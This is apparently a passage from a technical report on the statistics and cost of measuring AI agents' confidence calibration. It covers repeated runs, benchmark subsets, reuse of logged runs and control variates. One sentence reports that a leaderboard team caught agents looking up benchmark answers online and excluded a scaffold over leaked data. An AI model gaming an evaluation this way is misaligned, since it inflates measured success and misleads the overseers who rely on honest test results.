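Failed runs often cost more than successful ones, because an agent that hasn't solved its task keeps working until time runs out, and each step resends a longer history. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6-astra cost an average of $101 per solved task and $664 per unsolved task. This makes conformal thresholds more expensive to set, because they depend on the number of failures. Collecting the 29 failures needed to limit missed failures to 10% with 95% confidence would take about 56 runs of this agent and cost about $22,000, including $19,000 for the failed runs.

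Stopping every run after one hour would have cut spending across all models by 82%, but it would also have turned 42% of the successes into failures. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising compute limits changes both measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. A calibrator fitted on one-hour runs therefore predicts success within one hour, and an operator who allows three hours needs a different calibrator.

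Making the agent more efficient has a similar drawback. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, traced up to 22.75% of task cost to rereading code, rewriting similar scripts and repeating tests. Giving agents written guidance reduced total cost by 8 to 42%, but confidence data collected before an agent's instructions change may no longer apply. Prompt caching is safer because it lowers the bill without changing the instructions.

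Grading runs can add substantially to their cost when a program can't check the results. *LongSearchEval* (2026) estimates $1,812 for collecting its web-search runs and $1,131 for grading them with language models, an extra 62%. The grading estimate covers writing the marking criteria, checking sources, running two separate judges and using an arbiter when they disagree.

Confidence scores that compare several attempts at the same task multiply the cost of the runs. Bouchard and Chauhan made three comparison runs for every run they evaluated, so each evaluated outcome took four runs. That costs $7.36 at $1.84 a run, or about $194 at $48.41 a run. A researcher can recover some of this cost by labelling all four attempts and scoring each against the other three, but the four results still come from one task.

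### How much a repeat is worth

Two runs of the same task usually give less information than runs of two different tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, which produces variation between tasks, and an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, which produces variation within a task. Write $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ for these two variances. For $n$ tasks with $K$ runs each, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average result as

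$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}.$$

More repeats shrink only the second term. Let $\sigma^2=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2$ be the total variance and $\rho=\sigma_b^2/\sigma^2$ the share that lies between tasks. This share is also the correlation between two results on the same task. Substituting $\sigma_b^2=\rho\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_w^2=(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2}{nK}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr].$$

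With $nK$ independent runs, the variance would be $\sigma^2/(nK)$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size. Suppose an agent makes four runs on each of 100 tasks and $\rho=0.6$. The design effect is $1+3\times0.6=2.8$, so the 400 runs give as much information as $400/2.8\approx143$ independent runs. The 300 repeats therefore add about as much information as running 43 new tasks once each.

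The table gives effective sample sizes for 100 tasks. Its lowest and highest values of $\rho$ are the extremes that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA.

| Runs per task | Total runs | $\rho=0.3$ | $\rho=0.6$ | $\rho=0.77$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 154 | 125 | 113 |
| 4 | 400 | 211 | 143 | 121 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 270 | 156 | 126 |
| Unlimited | – | 333 | 167 | 130 |

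For a confidence metric, the relevant $\rho$ is that of the quantity the metric averages, which is $c_i-Y_i$ for the signed gap. If the agent always states the same confidence, the gap has the same $\rho$ as the outcomes. If its confidence equals each task's true success rate, the gap averages zero on every task, so $\rho$ is 0 and a repeat adds as much precision as a new task. Stated confidence usually tracks difficulty only weakly, so the $\rho$ of the outcomes is a reasonable planning value. A small pilot with two or three runs per task can check it.

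New tasks may have to be written, though, and repeats don't. Suppose a new task costs $a$ to write and each run costs $r$. For a fixed budget, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest variance is

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{a}{r}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

A GAIA question takes about two hours to write and check, which costs $100 at $50 an hour. With $\rho=0.6$, the best $K$ is then about 6 if a run costs $2 and about 1 if it costs $50. If the tasks already exist, $a$ is zero and one run per task is best until the tasks run out. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) traces cost-based allocation rules like this to earlier research on testing search engines.

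More tasks have limits too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) studies how reliably a leaderboard separates models when their relative performance depends on the benchmark and the scaffold. With unlimited tasks, reliability still can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{BM}^2/n_b+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a+\sigma_{BMA}^2/(n_bn_a)},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, the other variances measure how much a model's advantage changes with the benchmark, the scaffold or both, and $n_b$ and $n_a$ count benchmarks and scaffolds. If the benchmark variance is half of $\sigma_M^2$ and the other two are zero, one benchmark gives a reliability of at most 0.67, and four give at most 0.89. An agent's overconfidence probably also differs between benchmarks. A thousand more airline tasks would measure it precisely for airline customers but say little about software repair.

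### What studies of repeated runs found

Bjarnason and colleagues used their ten passes over 500 software repair tasks to calculate how many passes per agent are needed to compare agents. The median standard deviation between passes was 1.5 percentage points. At that level, detecting a two-point difference in success rate with 80% power takes about 9 passes per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Running 9 passes for each of two agents means 9,000 runs, which would cost about $29,000 at the median SWE-bench price in the table above.

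These numbers apply to a fixed set of 500 tasks. The paper doesn't report $\rho$, but one can estimate it from a coding agent that solved 34.4% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. The within-task variance is about $500\times0.015^2=0.11$, half of the total variance of 0.23, so $\rho$ is about 0.5. A single pass estimates this agent's success rate on new tasks of the same kind to within about 4.2 points, and nine passes reduce that margin only to about 3.1 points. When two agents are compared on the same tasks, some of the variation between tasks cancels.

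Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran a single task 584 times. The task was to improve the code that trains a model to predict flight delays, and the score was how well the new model ranked late flights above punctual ones. They ran six pairings of agent and language model 52 times each under the same conditions. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the worse one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliably comparing the two agents that differed most would take 39 runs per agent on one model and 113 on another. Because they used only one task, the study can't show whether the better agent would also be better at other work.

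Repeating only the final test can also miss variation between separate attempts to improve an agent. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that automatically rewrite an agent's prompts, skills or memory and keep the versions that score best. The researchers repeated the whole process 1,030 times and tested the results in over 2.1 million runs. The standard deviation was 1.0 to 4.5 points when they retested the same version, and up to 12.3 points between versions from separate attempts. Detecting a typical published advantage of 3.4 points would take 5 to 23 repetitions of the whole process per method, depending on the benchmark.

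*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), which mostly covers shorter reasoning problems, ran each configuration 30 times and found that the best strategy on one question set beat its closest rival in only 77% of paired runs.

All of these studies measure success or quality, not confidence, so we can't use their run counts to say how many runs it takes to estimate ECE or AUROC. The counts apply most closely to the signed gap, because if an agent's confidence hardly changes between attempts at a task, its gap varies from pass to pass about as much as its success rate. In that case, detecting a two-point difference between two agents' gaps on Bjarnason and colleagues' tasks would also take about 9 passes per agent, and detecting that one agent's gap is two points from zero would take about 5. The lesson from Zeng and colleagues also applies to calibrators. Testing one fitted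 calibrator many times shows how good that calibrator is, but judging the fitting method requires refitting it on new runs.

### When repeats are essential

Operators sometimes need to tell successful attempts at a task from failed ones, for example to stop a failing run or choose among several finished ones. One run per task can't show whether a confidence score helps with this, because a score that only separates easy tasks from hard ones can still have a high pooled AUROC.

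*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, although it can't distinguish between runs of the same task. In the collections of runs studied in the paper, more than 99.9% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC contained two runs that differed in model, task or both.

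Within-task AUROC, which Hathidara also used, needs tasks with both successes and failures. In three public collections, only 22.0%, 27.6% and 21.9% of model-task pairs had both outcomes. The share depends on the number of attempts. If the success probability is $q$, the chance of seeing both outcomes in $K$ attempts is

$$1-q^K-(1-q)^K.$$

At $q=0.9$, the chance that a task's attempts include both a success and a failure is 34% for four attempts and 65% for ten. In two further collections with ten attempts per task, 40.6% and 34.8% of tasks had both outcomes.

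For this purpose, repeats are worth more than new tasks. If a score can't rank attempts at all, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' formula for the chance variation in within-task AUROC leads to an approximate standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{K+1}{12\,K(K-1)\,n\,\sigma_w^2}}.$$

Suppose the total outcome variance is 0.2 and $\rho=0.6$, so $\sigma_w^2=0.08$. The table shows what it takes to detect a within-task AUROC of 0.60 with 80% power.

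| Attempts per task | Tasks | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 2,450 |
| 4 | 340 | 1,360 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks are therefore better than two attempts at each of 1,000. One attempt per task is not enough, however many tasks there are. The calculation only tests whether the score ranks attempts better than chance, and 100 tasks may still give an imprecise estimate of how well the score would do on other tasks.

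### Running only part of a benchmark

Researchers can also save money by skipping tasks that don't help much in telling which agent is better. Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved, since nearly every agent solves the easiest tasks and fails the hardest. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks. In several tests on new agents and scaffolds, the rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmark, with the best rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. Predictions of the actual scores were less reliable, with the share of variance explained falling from 0.90 to as low as 0.54.

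The number of tasks needed varies widely between benchmarks, even just to rank agents. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks to see when a partial run would support the same choice between two agents as the full run. The criteria were at most 5% wrong decisions of each kind and at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. Meeting them took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, 25% on tau-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified, while on SWE-bench Lite even 95% was not enough.

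A subset of tasks chosen to rank agents can badly distort measured calibration. Ranking depends only on which agent does better, but calibration compares confidence with the actual success rate, which changes with the mix of easy and hard tasks. The following results for one agent show how this happens.

| Tasks | Share of benchmark | Stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
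| Medium | 40% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 40% | 0.50 | 0.05 |

On the full benchmark, with enough runs to ignore chance, the signed gap is +0.21, the ECE is 0.27 and the AUROC is 0.87. On the medium tasks alone, the gap and the ECE are both 0.15, and the AUROC is 0.50 because every run has the same confidence. Using only the medium tasks therefore makes the agent look better calibrated and its confidence look useless for ranking runs. A second agent that succeeds more often at every difficulty level would still have a higher success rate on this subset.

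Reweighting can't repair this, because the subset has no easy or hard tasks to give more weight to. A random subset avoids the problem. So does sampling from every difficulty level and weighting the results back to the original mix, though this loses some precision. If 60 of 100 runs are on medium tasks that make up 40% of the benchmark, the weighted results are about as precise as 86 independent runs when outcomes vary equally at every level.

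### Two targets at $2 and $50 a run

The first target is to detect ten points of overconfidence with 80% power, which takes 157 independent runs. The second is to distinguish two confidence scores with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75 on the same runs, also with 80% power. This takes 840 runs if half of them succeed and the two AUROC estimates are correlated at 0.5. The designs below that repeat tasks assume $\rho=0.6$, and all prices exclude labelling.

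| Target | Design | Runs | At $2 | At $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-point gap | 157 tasks, once each | 157 | $314 | $7,850 |
| Ten-point gap | 110 tasks, 4 times each | 440 | $880 | $22,000 |
| Ten-point gap | 100 tasks, 11 times each | 1,100 | $2,200 | $55,000 |
| AUROC 0.70 or 0.75 | 840 tasks, half solved | 840 | $1,680 | $42,000 |
| AUROC 0.70 or 0.75 | 2,900 tasks, 10% solved | 2,900 | $5,800 | $145,000 |
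| AUROC 0.70 or 0.75 | 840 tasks, with 3 comparison runs each | 3,360 | $6,720 | $168,000 |

A researcher who has only 100 tasks can reach the first target by running each one 11 times, or by writing 57 more and running all 157 once. Writing the new tasks would cost $5,700, at two hours per task and $50 an hour. If each run costs $2, repeating the existing tasks is cheaper, at $2,200 compared with about $6,000 for writing new ones and running the full set. If each run costs $50, adding new tasks is cheaper, at about $13,600 compared with $55,000.

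## What experiments with logged and other agents' runs show

A researcher who can't afford 157 new runs may be able to use existing ones. Developers keep logs of earlier tests, and some research groups publish theirs. The larger logs hold tens of thousands of runs. But logged runs come from an older version of the agent, from other agents or from other tasks, and this mismatch can cause an error that doesn't shrink as the log grows.

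### What has to stay the same

Old runs of an agent remain valid if its model, prompt, tools, limits, tasks and grading haven't changed. Developers can't always check this. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some providers swap the model behind an unchanged address without notice.

Other agents' runs on the same tasks can help estimate a new agent's success rate if the tasks that are hard for those agents also tend to be hard for the new one. Using those runs to build a calibrator also requires that a given signal, such as a stated confidence of 0.9 or a command repeated five times, correspond to the same chance of success for the new agent as for the old ones. If the runs come from other tasks, the signal must also correspond to the same chance of success on both sets of tasks.

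The outcome labels also have to be valid. The leaderboard team caught agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and had to exclude one scaffold because of leaked data. Successes that depend on looked-up answers or leaked data make high confidence look justified, but they won't recur on new tasks.

Cao compiled some of the counts below in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026), and others come from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

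| Log | Runs | Tasks | Agents | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent coding runs | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 models | Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 model | Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified, repeated passes | 60,000 | 500 | 3 models, 2 scaffolds | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| TerminalBench | 52,104 | 89 | 49 models, 26 scaffolds | Cao |
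| Nine benchmarks | 21,730 | Varies | 9 models | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
| Toolathlon | 7,116 | 108 | 22 models | Shi and colleagues |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified, single pass | 5,000 | 500 | 10 models | Cao |

Not all of these runs are usable. A third of the TerminalBench entries contain no steps. A run must also include the calibrator's inputs, and a researcher can't recover a stated confidence if the agent was never asked for one. The 48 inputs that Zhang and colleagues use require token probabilities, which Claude doesn't provide. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 31 counts and rates of visible behaviour, such as repeated actions and error messages. Researchers can compute inputs like these from any log that records actions and responses.

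### Old runs of the same agent

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data. Its developers test it repeatedly on 519 questions, which takes about three hours each time. She and Lin used 287 earlier tests to shorten 287 later ones, then compared the estimated success rates with those from the full tests.

Copying old results gave less accurate estimates than random sampling. This method skipped any question the agent had nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the past week, and assumed the usual result. When it ran 69% of the questions, its estimates were off by 1.54 percentage points on average. A random sample of 67% of the questions, which used no past results, was off by only 0.93 points. Copying counts a question with a 97% pass rate as a certain pass, and it misses any change in the agent's results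 on the skipped questions, which may be exactly what the developers want to detect.

Using the old results to choose the questions worked better. She and Lin estimated each question's difficulty, divided the questions into groups of similar difficulty and ran one from each group. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.40 points, compared with 1.79 for a random sample. A random sample would need about 260 questions to do as well. The same selection also reduced the error for five other families of agents, from 1.86 points to 1.47. Using one day of old tests worked almost as well as using four weeks.

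These results are for success rates. They suggest a way to pick representative tasks for measuring calibration, but the agent still has to attempt those tasks and state its confidence.

### Other agents' runs on the same tasks

Shi and colleagues trained two predictors on unfinished runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. They held out one agent at a time, trained on the rest, and stopped the held-out agent's runs as soon as either predictor's confidence reached a set threshold. On SWE-bench Verified, a threshold of 0.95 saved 26% of the steps and changed each agent's measured success rate by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

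The predictors transferred less well to an unseen scaffold than to an unseen model. On TerminalBench with a threshold of 0.85, predictions of success were right 81.8% of the time for an unseen model and 69.0% for an unseen scaffold. All of these predictions had a confidence of at least 0.85, so the predictors were overconfident by at least 16 points on the unseen scaffold. The 69.0% figure comes from roughly 420 stopped runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Shi and colleagues point out that the predictors learn from the order and rhythm of an agent's steps, which the scaffold determines.

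Predictions of failure were correct 88.0% of the time for unseen models and 91.8% for unseen scaffolds. However, about two thirds of the TerminalBench runs that Cao analysed were failures, so many of these predictions would have been right by chance.

Cao tested whether calibration fails a little for every new agent or badly for a few, using a version of the same predictors on 4,989 SWE-bench Verified runs from ten agents. Overall, when the predictors stopped a run, their average confidence exceeded the success rate by only 0.019 for predicted successes and the failure rate by 0.106 for predicted failures. But for GPT-5 mini, the gap on predicted successes was 0.186, measured on 235 stopped runs. An operator who looked only at the average would have expected the threshold to be safe for this agent.

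In both studies, the tasks stayed in the training data when an agent was held out, so a predictor could do well by memorizing which tasks are hard. In the runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, each task's failure rate alone gave a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945. Shi and colleagues found that removing the task description barely reduced accuracy, but an agent's commands and the replies it gets can also identify a task. Testing how well a calibrator works on new tasks requires holding out each test task for all agents at once.

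### Runs on other tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained a calibrator on one question set and applied it to others without adjustment. The table compares this calibrator with one trained on the target set. All figures are for the version that drops unhelpful inputs.

| Trained on | Applied to | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on target | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
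| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the calibrator trained on SimpleQA outperformed direct training on HotpotQA. But with 500 questions, chance alone could produce the 0.012 difference in ECE, so it is safer to say that the two did equally well. The failures on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and HLE (extremely hard expert questions) are far too large to be due to chance.

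Zhang and colleagues attribute the HLE failure to a difference in reasoning, since MMLU-Pro is multiple choice and HLE mostly is not. The AUROC results make it doubtful that this is the main cause. If the signals meant something different on HLE, the borrowed calibrator should have ranked the HLE runs less accurately than one trained on HLE. It ranked them equally well, and only the level of its confidence was wrong.

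A change in the base rate of success would produce this pattern. Judging from the Brier scores, the agent succeeded on about 85% of the MMLU-Pro questions and about 10% of the HLE questions. A calibrator trained mostly on successes will predict success on new tasks too. The reverse transfers fit this explanation, because calibrators trained on HLE had larger errors on easier tasks. Their ECE was 0.27 on GPQA and 0.30 on GAIA, where the agent probably succeeded a little under half the time. It was 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.75 on MATH500, where the agent succeeded over 90% of the time.

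Changing the model can have the same effect. A calibrator that was moved from SimpleQA to MATH500 had an ECE of 0.081 with GPT-4.1 and 0.476 with GPT-4o, although its AUROC was higher with GPT-4o. AUROC did drop on GPQA, from 0.706 to 0.629, which suggests that some signals mean something different there.

Training a calibrator on many kinds of tasks helps. On GAIA, calibrators trained on a single domain had an ECE of about 0.26, while one that Zhang and colleagues trained on seven question sets together had an ECE of 0.118, a clear improvement. Compared with a calibrator trained on GAIA itself, it had a lower ECE (better) but also a lower AUROC (worse). As an earlier section showed, 165 tasks are too few to tell which of these two is better.

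### Correcting the level with a few new runs

If only the base rate has changed, there is a simple correction. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the success rate in the borrowed runs and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the new agent's. The corrected confidence $c'$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\log\frac{c}{1-c}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

This assumes that successful runs look the same in the old and new data, as do failed runs. Cao applied it using each new agent's true success rate, which an operator wouldn't know. The average gap for predicted failures fell from 0.106 to 0.042. For GPT-5 mini's predicted successes it fell only from 0.186 to 0.142, so most of that agent's error had some other cause.

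The formula can also overcorrect. The MMLU-Pro calibrator's average confidence on HLE was roughly 0.60, already lower than on MMLU-Pro. Adjusting for a drop in the base rate from 85% to 10% would turn 0.60 into about 0.03, well below the actual success rate of 0.10. HLE runs probably show more signs of trouble even when they succeed, which the formula doesn't account for.

It is usually better to estimate the correction from new outcomes:

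1. Leave the borrowed calibrator unchanged and use it to score the new runs.
2. Fit the calibration-slope regression from an earlier section to these scores and the new outcomes. This gives an intercept $a$ and a slope $b$.
3. For later runs, use $c'=\sigma\bigl(a+b\log\frac{c}{1-c}\bigr)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.
4. Test the result on runs that played no part in the fit.

With 25 new runs, it is best to fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept, because the slope's standard error would be around 0.45 even if the scores were well spread out. Fitting the intercept matches the average confidence to the observed success rate. On HLE, that would reduce an error of 0.50 to a typical error of 0.06. If the success rate is 10%, there is a 7% chance that all 25 runs fail, and the fitted intercept would then be minus infinity. Adding half a success and half a failure to the data prevents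 this.

None of this changes the ranking of runs as long as the slope is positive. It would fix the transfer to HLE, where the ranking was fine, but would leave the AUROC on GPQA at 0.629.

### Reweighting the old runs

Sometimes the mix of tasks changes but the signals still mean the same thing. Suppose an old log has 800 runs on short tasks and 200 on long ones, but the agent will now face 20% short tasks and 80% long ones. Each run's weight is the new share of its task type divided by the old share. Runs on short tasks get $0.2/0.8=0.25$ and runs on long tasks get $0.8/0.2=4$. Weighted averages of the old runs then estimate the averages for the new mix.

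The cost is precision, because the 200 long runs now provide most of the evidence. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(800\times0.25+200\times4)^2}{800\times0.25^2+200\times4^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{3{,}250}\approx308.$$

So the 1,000 old runs give an estimate about as precise as 308 runs from the new mix would, assuming that outcomes vary equally for both types and that the new mix is known exactly.

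Reweighting costs little because it needs only a description of the new tasks, with no new outcomes. It can't help with types of task that are missing from the log. It also can't correct for a change, within a type, in how often the agent succeeds at a given stated confidence, and the weights would not reveal such a change. With many task features, a few old runs can get very large weights, so it is worth computing the effective sample size before trusting a reweighted result.

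### Partial pooling across agents

Partial pooling, which an earlier section used for tasks, also works for agents. Suppose other agents' signed gaps average $\bar g$ and vary between agents with standard deviation $\tau$. The new agent's gap, measured on $n$ runs with outcome variance $v$, is $\hat g$. The pooled estimate is

$$\lambda\hat g+(1-\lambda)\bar g,\qquad \lambda=\frac{n}{n+v/\tau^2}.$$

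The other agents together count as $v/\tau^2$ runs of the new agent, however large their logs are. In Cao's data, the corrected gaps for predicted successes spanned 0.165 across nine agents, which suggests a $\tau$ of about 0.055. Outcomes at such high confidence have a variance $v$ of about 0.05, so the other agents' roughly 2,000 stopped runs count as about 17 runs of the new agent.

Pooling helps with a typical agent but misleads with an unusual one. With 17 stopped runs of its own, GPT-5 mini would get a pooled estimate of about 0.08, halfway between its own gap of 0.142 and the average of 0.017. The operator would then see little more than half of the agent's gap.

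She and Lin tested a similar compromise for success rates, blending the results on the new questions with predictions from a model of past results. This lowered the average error from 6.37 to 5.51 points with 20 questions, but only from 1.43 to 1.40 with 200.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) learns from many tasks how to represent a run, then predicts a new run's outcome from its distance to a few labelled successes and failures. This method matched predictors trained separately for each task when labels were plentiful, and beat them when labels were few.

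### Control variates

Other agents' results can also make the estimate of a new agent's success rate more precise without replacing any of its runs. Suppose the new agent attempts 100 tasks drawn at random from a large benchmark and solves 60. Other agents have a pass rate of 55% on those 100 tasks but only 50% on the whole benchmark. The sample was therefore a little easier than the benchmark, and 60% is probably too high.

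A control variate makes this adjustment. Let $Y_i$ be the new agent's outcome on task $i$ and $X_i$ the other agents' pass rate on it. With bars for averages over the $n$ sampled tasks and $\mu_X$ for the average over all $N$ tasks, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y-\beta(\bar X-\mu_X),\qquad \beta=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.8, the estimate in the example is $60-0.8\times5=56\%$. A poor choice of $\beta$ makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, so the other agents don't have to closely resemble the new one.

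Let $r$ be the correlation between $X_i$ and $Y_i$, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the outcomes. For a claim about new tasks of the same kind, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\sigma^2\left[\frac{1-r^2}{n}+\frac{r^2}{N}\right].$$

With $r=0.6$ and a very large benchmark, the variance falls by 36%, so 100 runs give an estimate as precise as $100/0.64\approx156$ runs would otherwise give. Real benchmarks are smaller, which reduces the gain.

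| Correlation $r$ | 100 runs are worth, if other agents covered 165 tasks | 500 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 104 | 108 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 117 | 140 | 156 |
| 0.77 | 130 | 190 | 246 |

The last row is close to the maximum possible $r$. An agent's results vary by chance from run to run, and information about the task can't predict that variation. If differences between tasks make up 60% of the outcome variance, $r$ can't exceed $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$.

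She and Lin's results suggest that a correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Grouping questions by difficulty removes about the same variation as a control variate would. With 200 questions, grouping reduced the error as much as a control variate with a correlation of 0.62 would, but with 100 questions the equivalent correlation was only 0.43.

Other studies use different control variates. In *HERO*, Ruan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use prompt features whose averages they know precisely from earlier rounds of evaluation. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) uses signals from the target model and auxiliary models, which can be sampled as often as needed.

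### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a similar correction when labels are scarce. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites its introduction in 2023 by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. One has $n$ runs with true outcomes $Y_i$ and predicted outcomes $f_i$, plus $N$ further runs with predictions $\tilde f_j$ only. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i),$$

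and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}.$$

The first sum is precise but possibly biased, and the second measures the bias and removes it.

Suppose human experts grade 100 runs, and a language model grades those and another 1,000. The success rate is one half, and the model is wrong 10% of the time, equally often in each direction. The variance of the success rate estimated from both sets of grades is then $0.25/1{,}000+0.10/100=0.00125$, which is half the variance from the 100 expert labels alone and the same as from 200 expert labels.

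But the agent still has to complete the extra 1,000 runs. The method reduces grading costs, which matter for research reports and long answers, but it saves nothing when a program can grade the runs for free. Reducing the number of runs requires predictions based on data available without running the agent, such as other agents' results on the same tasks.

### Why the gain doesn't carry over to ECE

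The signed gap and the Brier score are averages over runs, so both methods work for them. The gain depends on how well the control variate predicts $c_i-Y_i$ for the signed gap, or its square for the Brier score. It may predict these less well than it predicts success.

ECE is harder to adjust because it sorts runs by the new agent's confidence, which the agent states only on tasks it attempts. To adjust the bin around 0.9, one would need other agents' average pass rate over all the tasks on which the new agent would report about 0.9, and nobody knows which tasks those are. Having the agent state its confidence before it starts a task would solve this part of the problem, because asking it about every task costs little.

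An adjustment can reduce the noise in each bin's gap, but the ECE would still use the gaps' absolute values, so any remaining noise would push it upward. Like the ECE, Ruan and colleagues' main estimate isn't a simple average, so they applied the control variate to the equation that defines the estimate rather than to the estimate itself. Such equations also define a logistic calibration curve, so the same approach could help estimate its intercept and slope more precisely. Ruan and colleagues tested their method on human annotators' labels, not on agents' confidence.

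### When borrowing beats running

Existing runs are most useful for estimating what a few new runs can't. Twenty-five new runs are too few to determine the weights of 48 inputs, but they can adjust the overall confidence level of a calibrator whose weights were fitted on existing runs. If that calibrator ranks the new runs well, the adjusted version should outperform any calibrator fitted on the 25 runs alone.

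For estimating a single number, a huge log whose answer is off by $b$ has a mean squared error of $b^2$, and $n$ new runs have one of $0.2/n$. A log that is off by 5 points is therefore as accurate as 80 new runs. At 10 points it is as accurate as 20 new runs, and at 30 points, about two. But $b$ is unknown until somebody makes new runs.

The case against borrowing runs from logs or other agents is clearest for conformal thresholds, because they depend on exchangeable runs. Borrowed runs can help build the confidence score, but setting the threshold requires new failed runs.

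A large transfer failure can be detected in a few runs. The MMLU-Pro calibrator predicted that about 60% of HLE runs would succeed, but 10% did. In eight runs, the chance of at most one success is less than 1% if the calibrator is right and 81% if the true success rate is 10%. GPT-5 mini's overconfidence takes more runs to detect. When the predictor forecast success, its confidence was about 97%, but 78% of those runs succeeded. Among 20 such runs, the chance of three or more failures is 2% if the confidence is right and 84% at the actual success rate. Collecting 20 predicted successes takes about 43 runs, and the operator has to let each one finish.

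Small studies can miss smaller failures. A study with 25 new runs has 80% power only for gaps of 25 points or more. Cao's attempt to repeat one finding on TerminalBench had 45 stopped runs from 14 tasks, and the interval for the gap ran from −0.109 to +0.256, which includes zero. A loss of ranking ability is even harder to detect. A researcher would need roughly 180 successes and 180 failures to notice that a borrowed calibrator has an AUROC of 0.63 on GPQA where a local one would have 0.71, and could use that many runs to train the local calibrator instead.

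## What comparisons of simulated and human users show

Each new run of a customer-service agent needs someone or something to play the customer. A fixed script can't do this, because nobody knows in advance what the agent will ask. A customer who wants to exchange a keyboard, for example, rarely states everything in the first message. The agent has to ask for an order number, explain what the policy allows and get consent before it changes anything.

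In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, a language model plays the customer. It gets instructions, such as which item to exchange and what to accept if that item is sold out, and writes the customer's messages. The agent has tools, a database and a company policy, but never sees the customer's instructions. After the conversation, a program checks the final state of the database and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. τ²-Bench adds telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also act, for example by switching off a phone's airplane mode.

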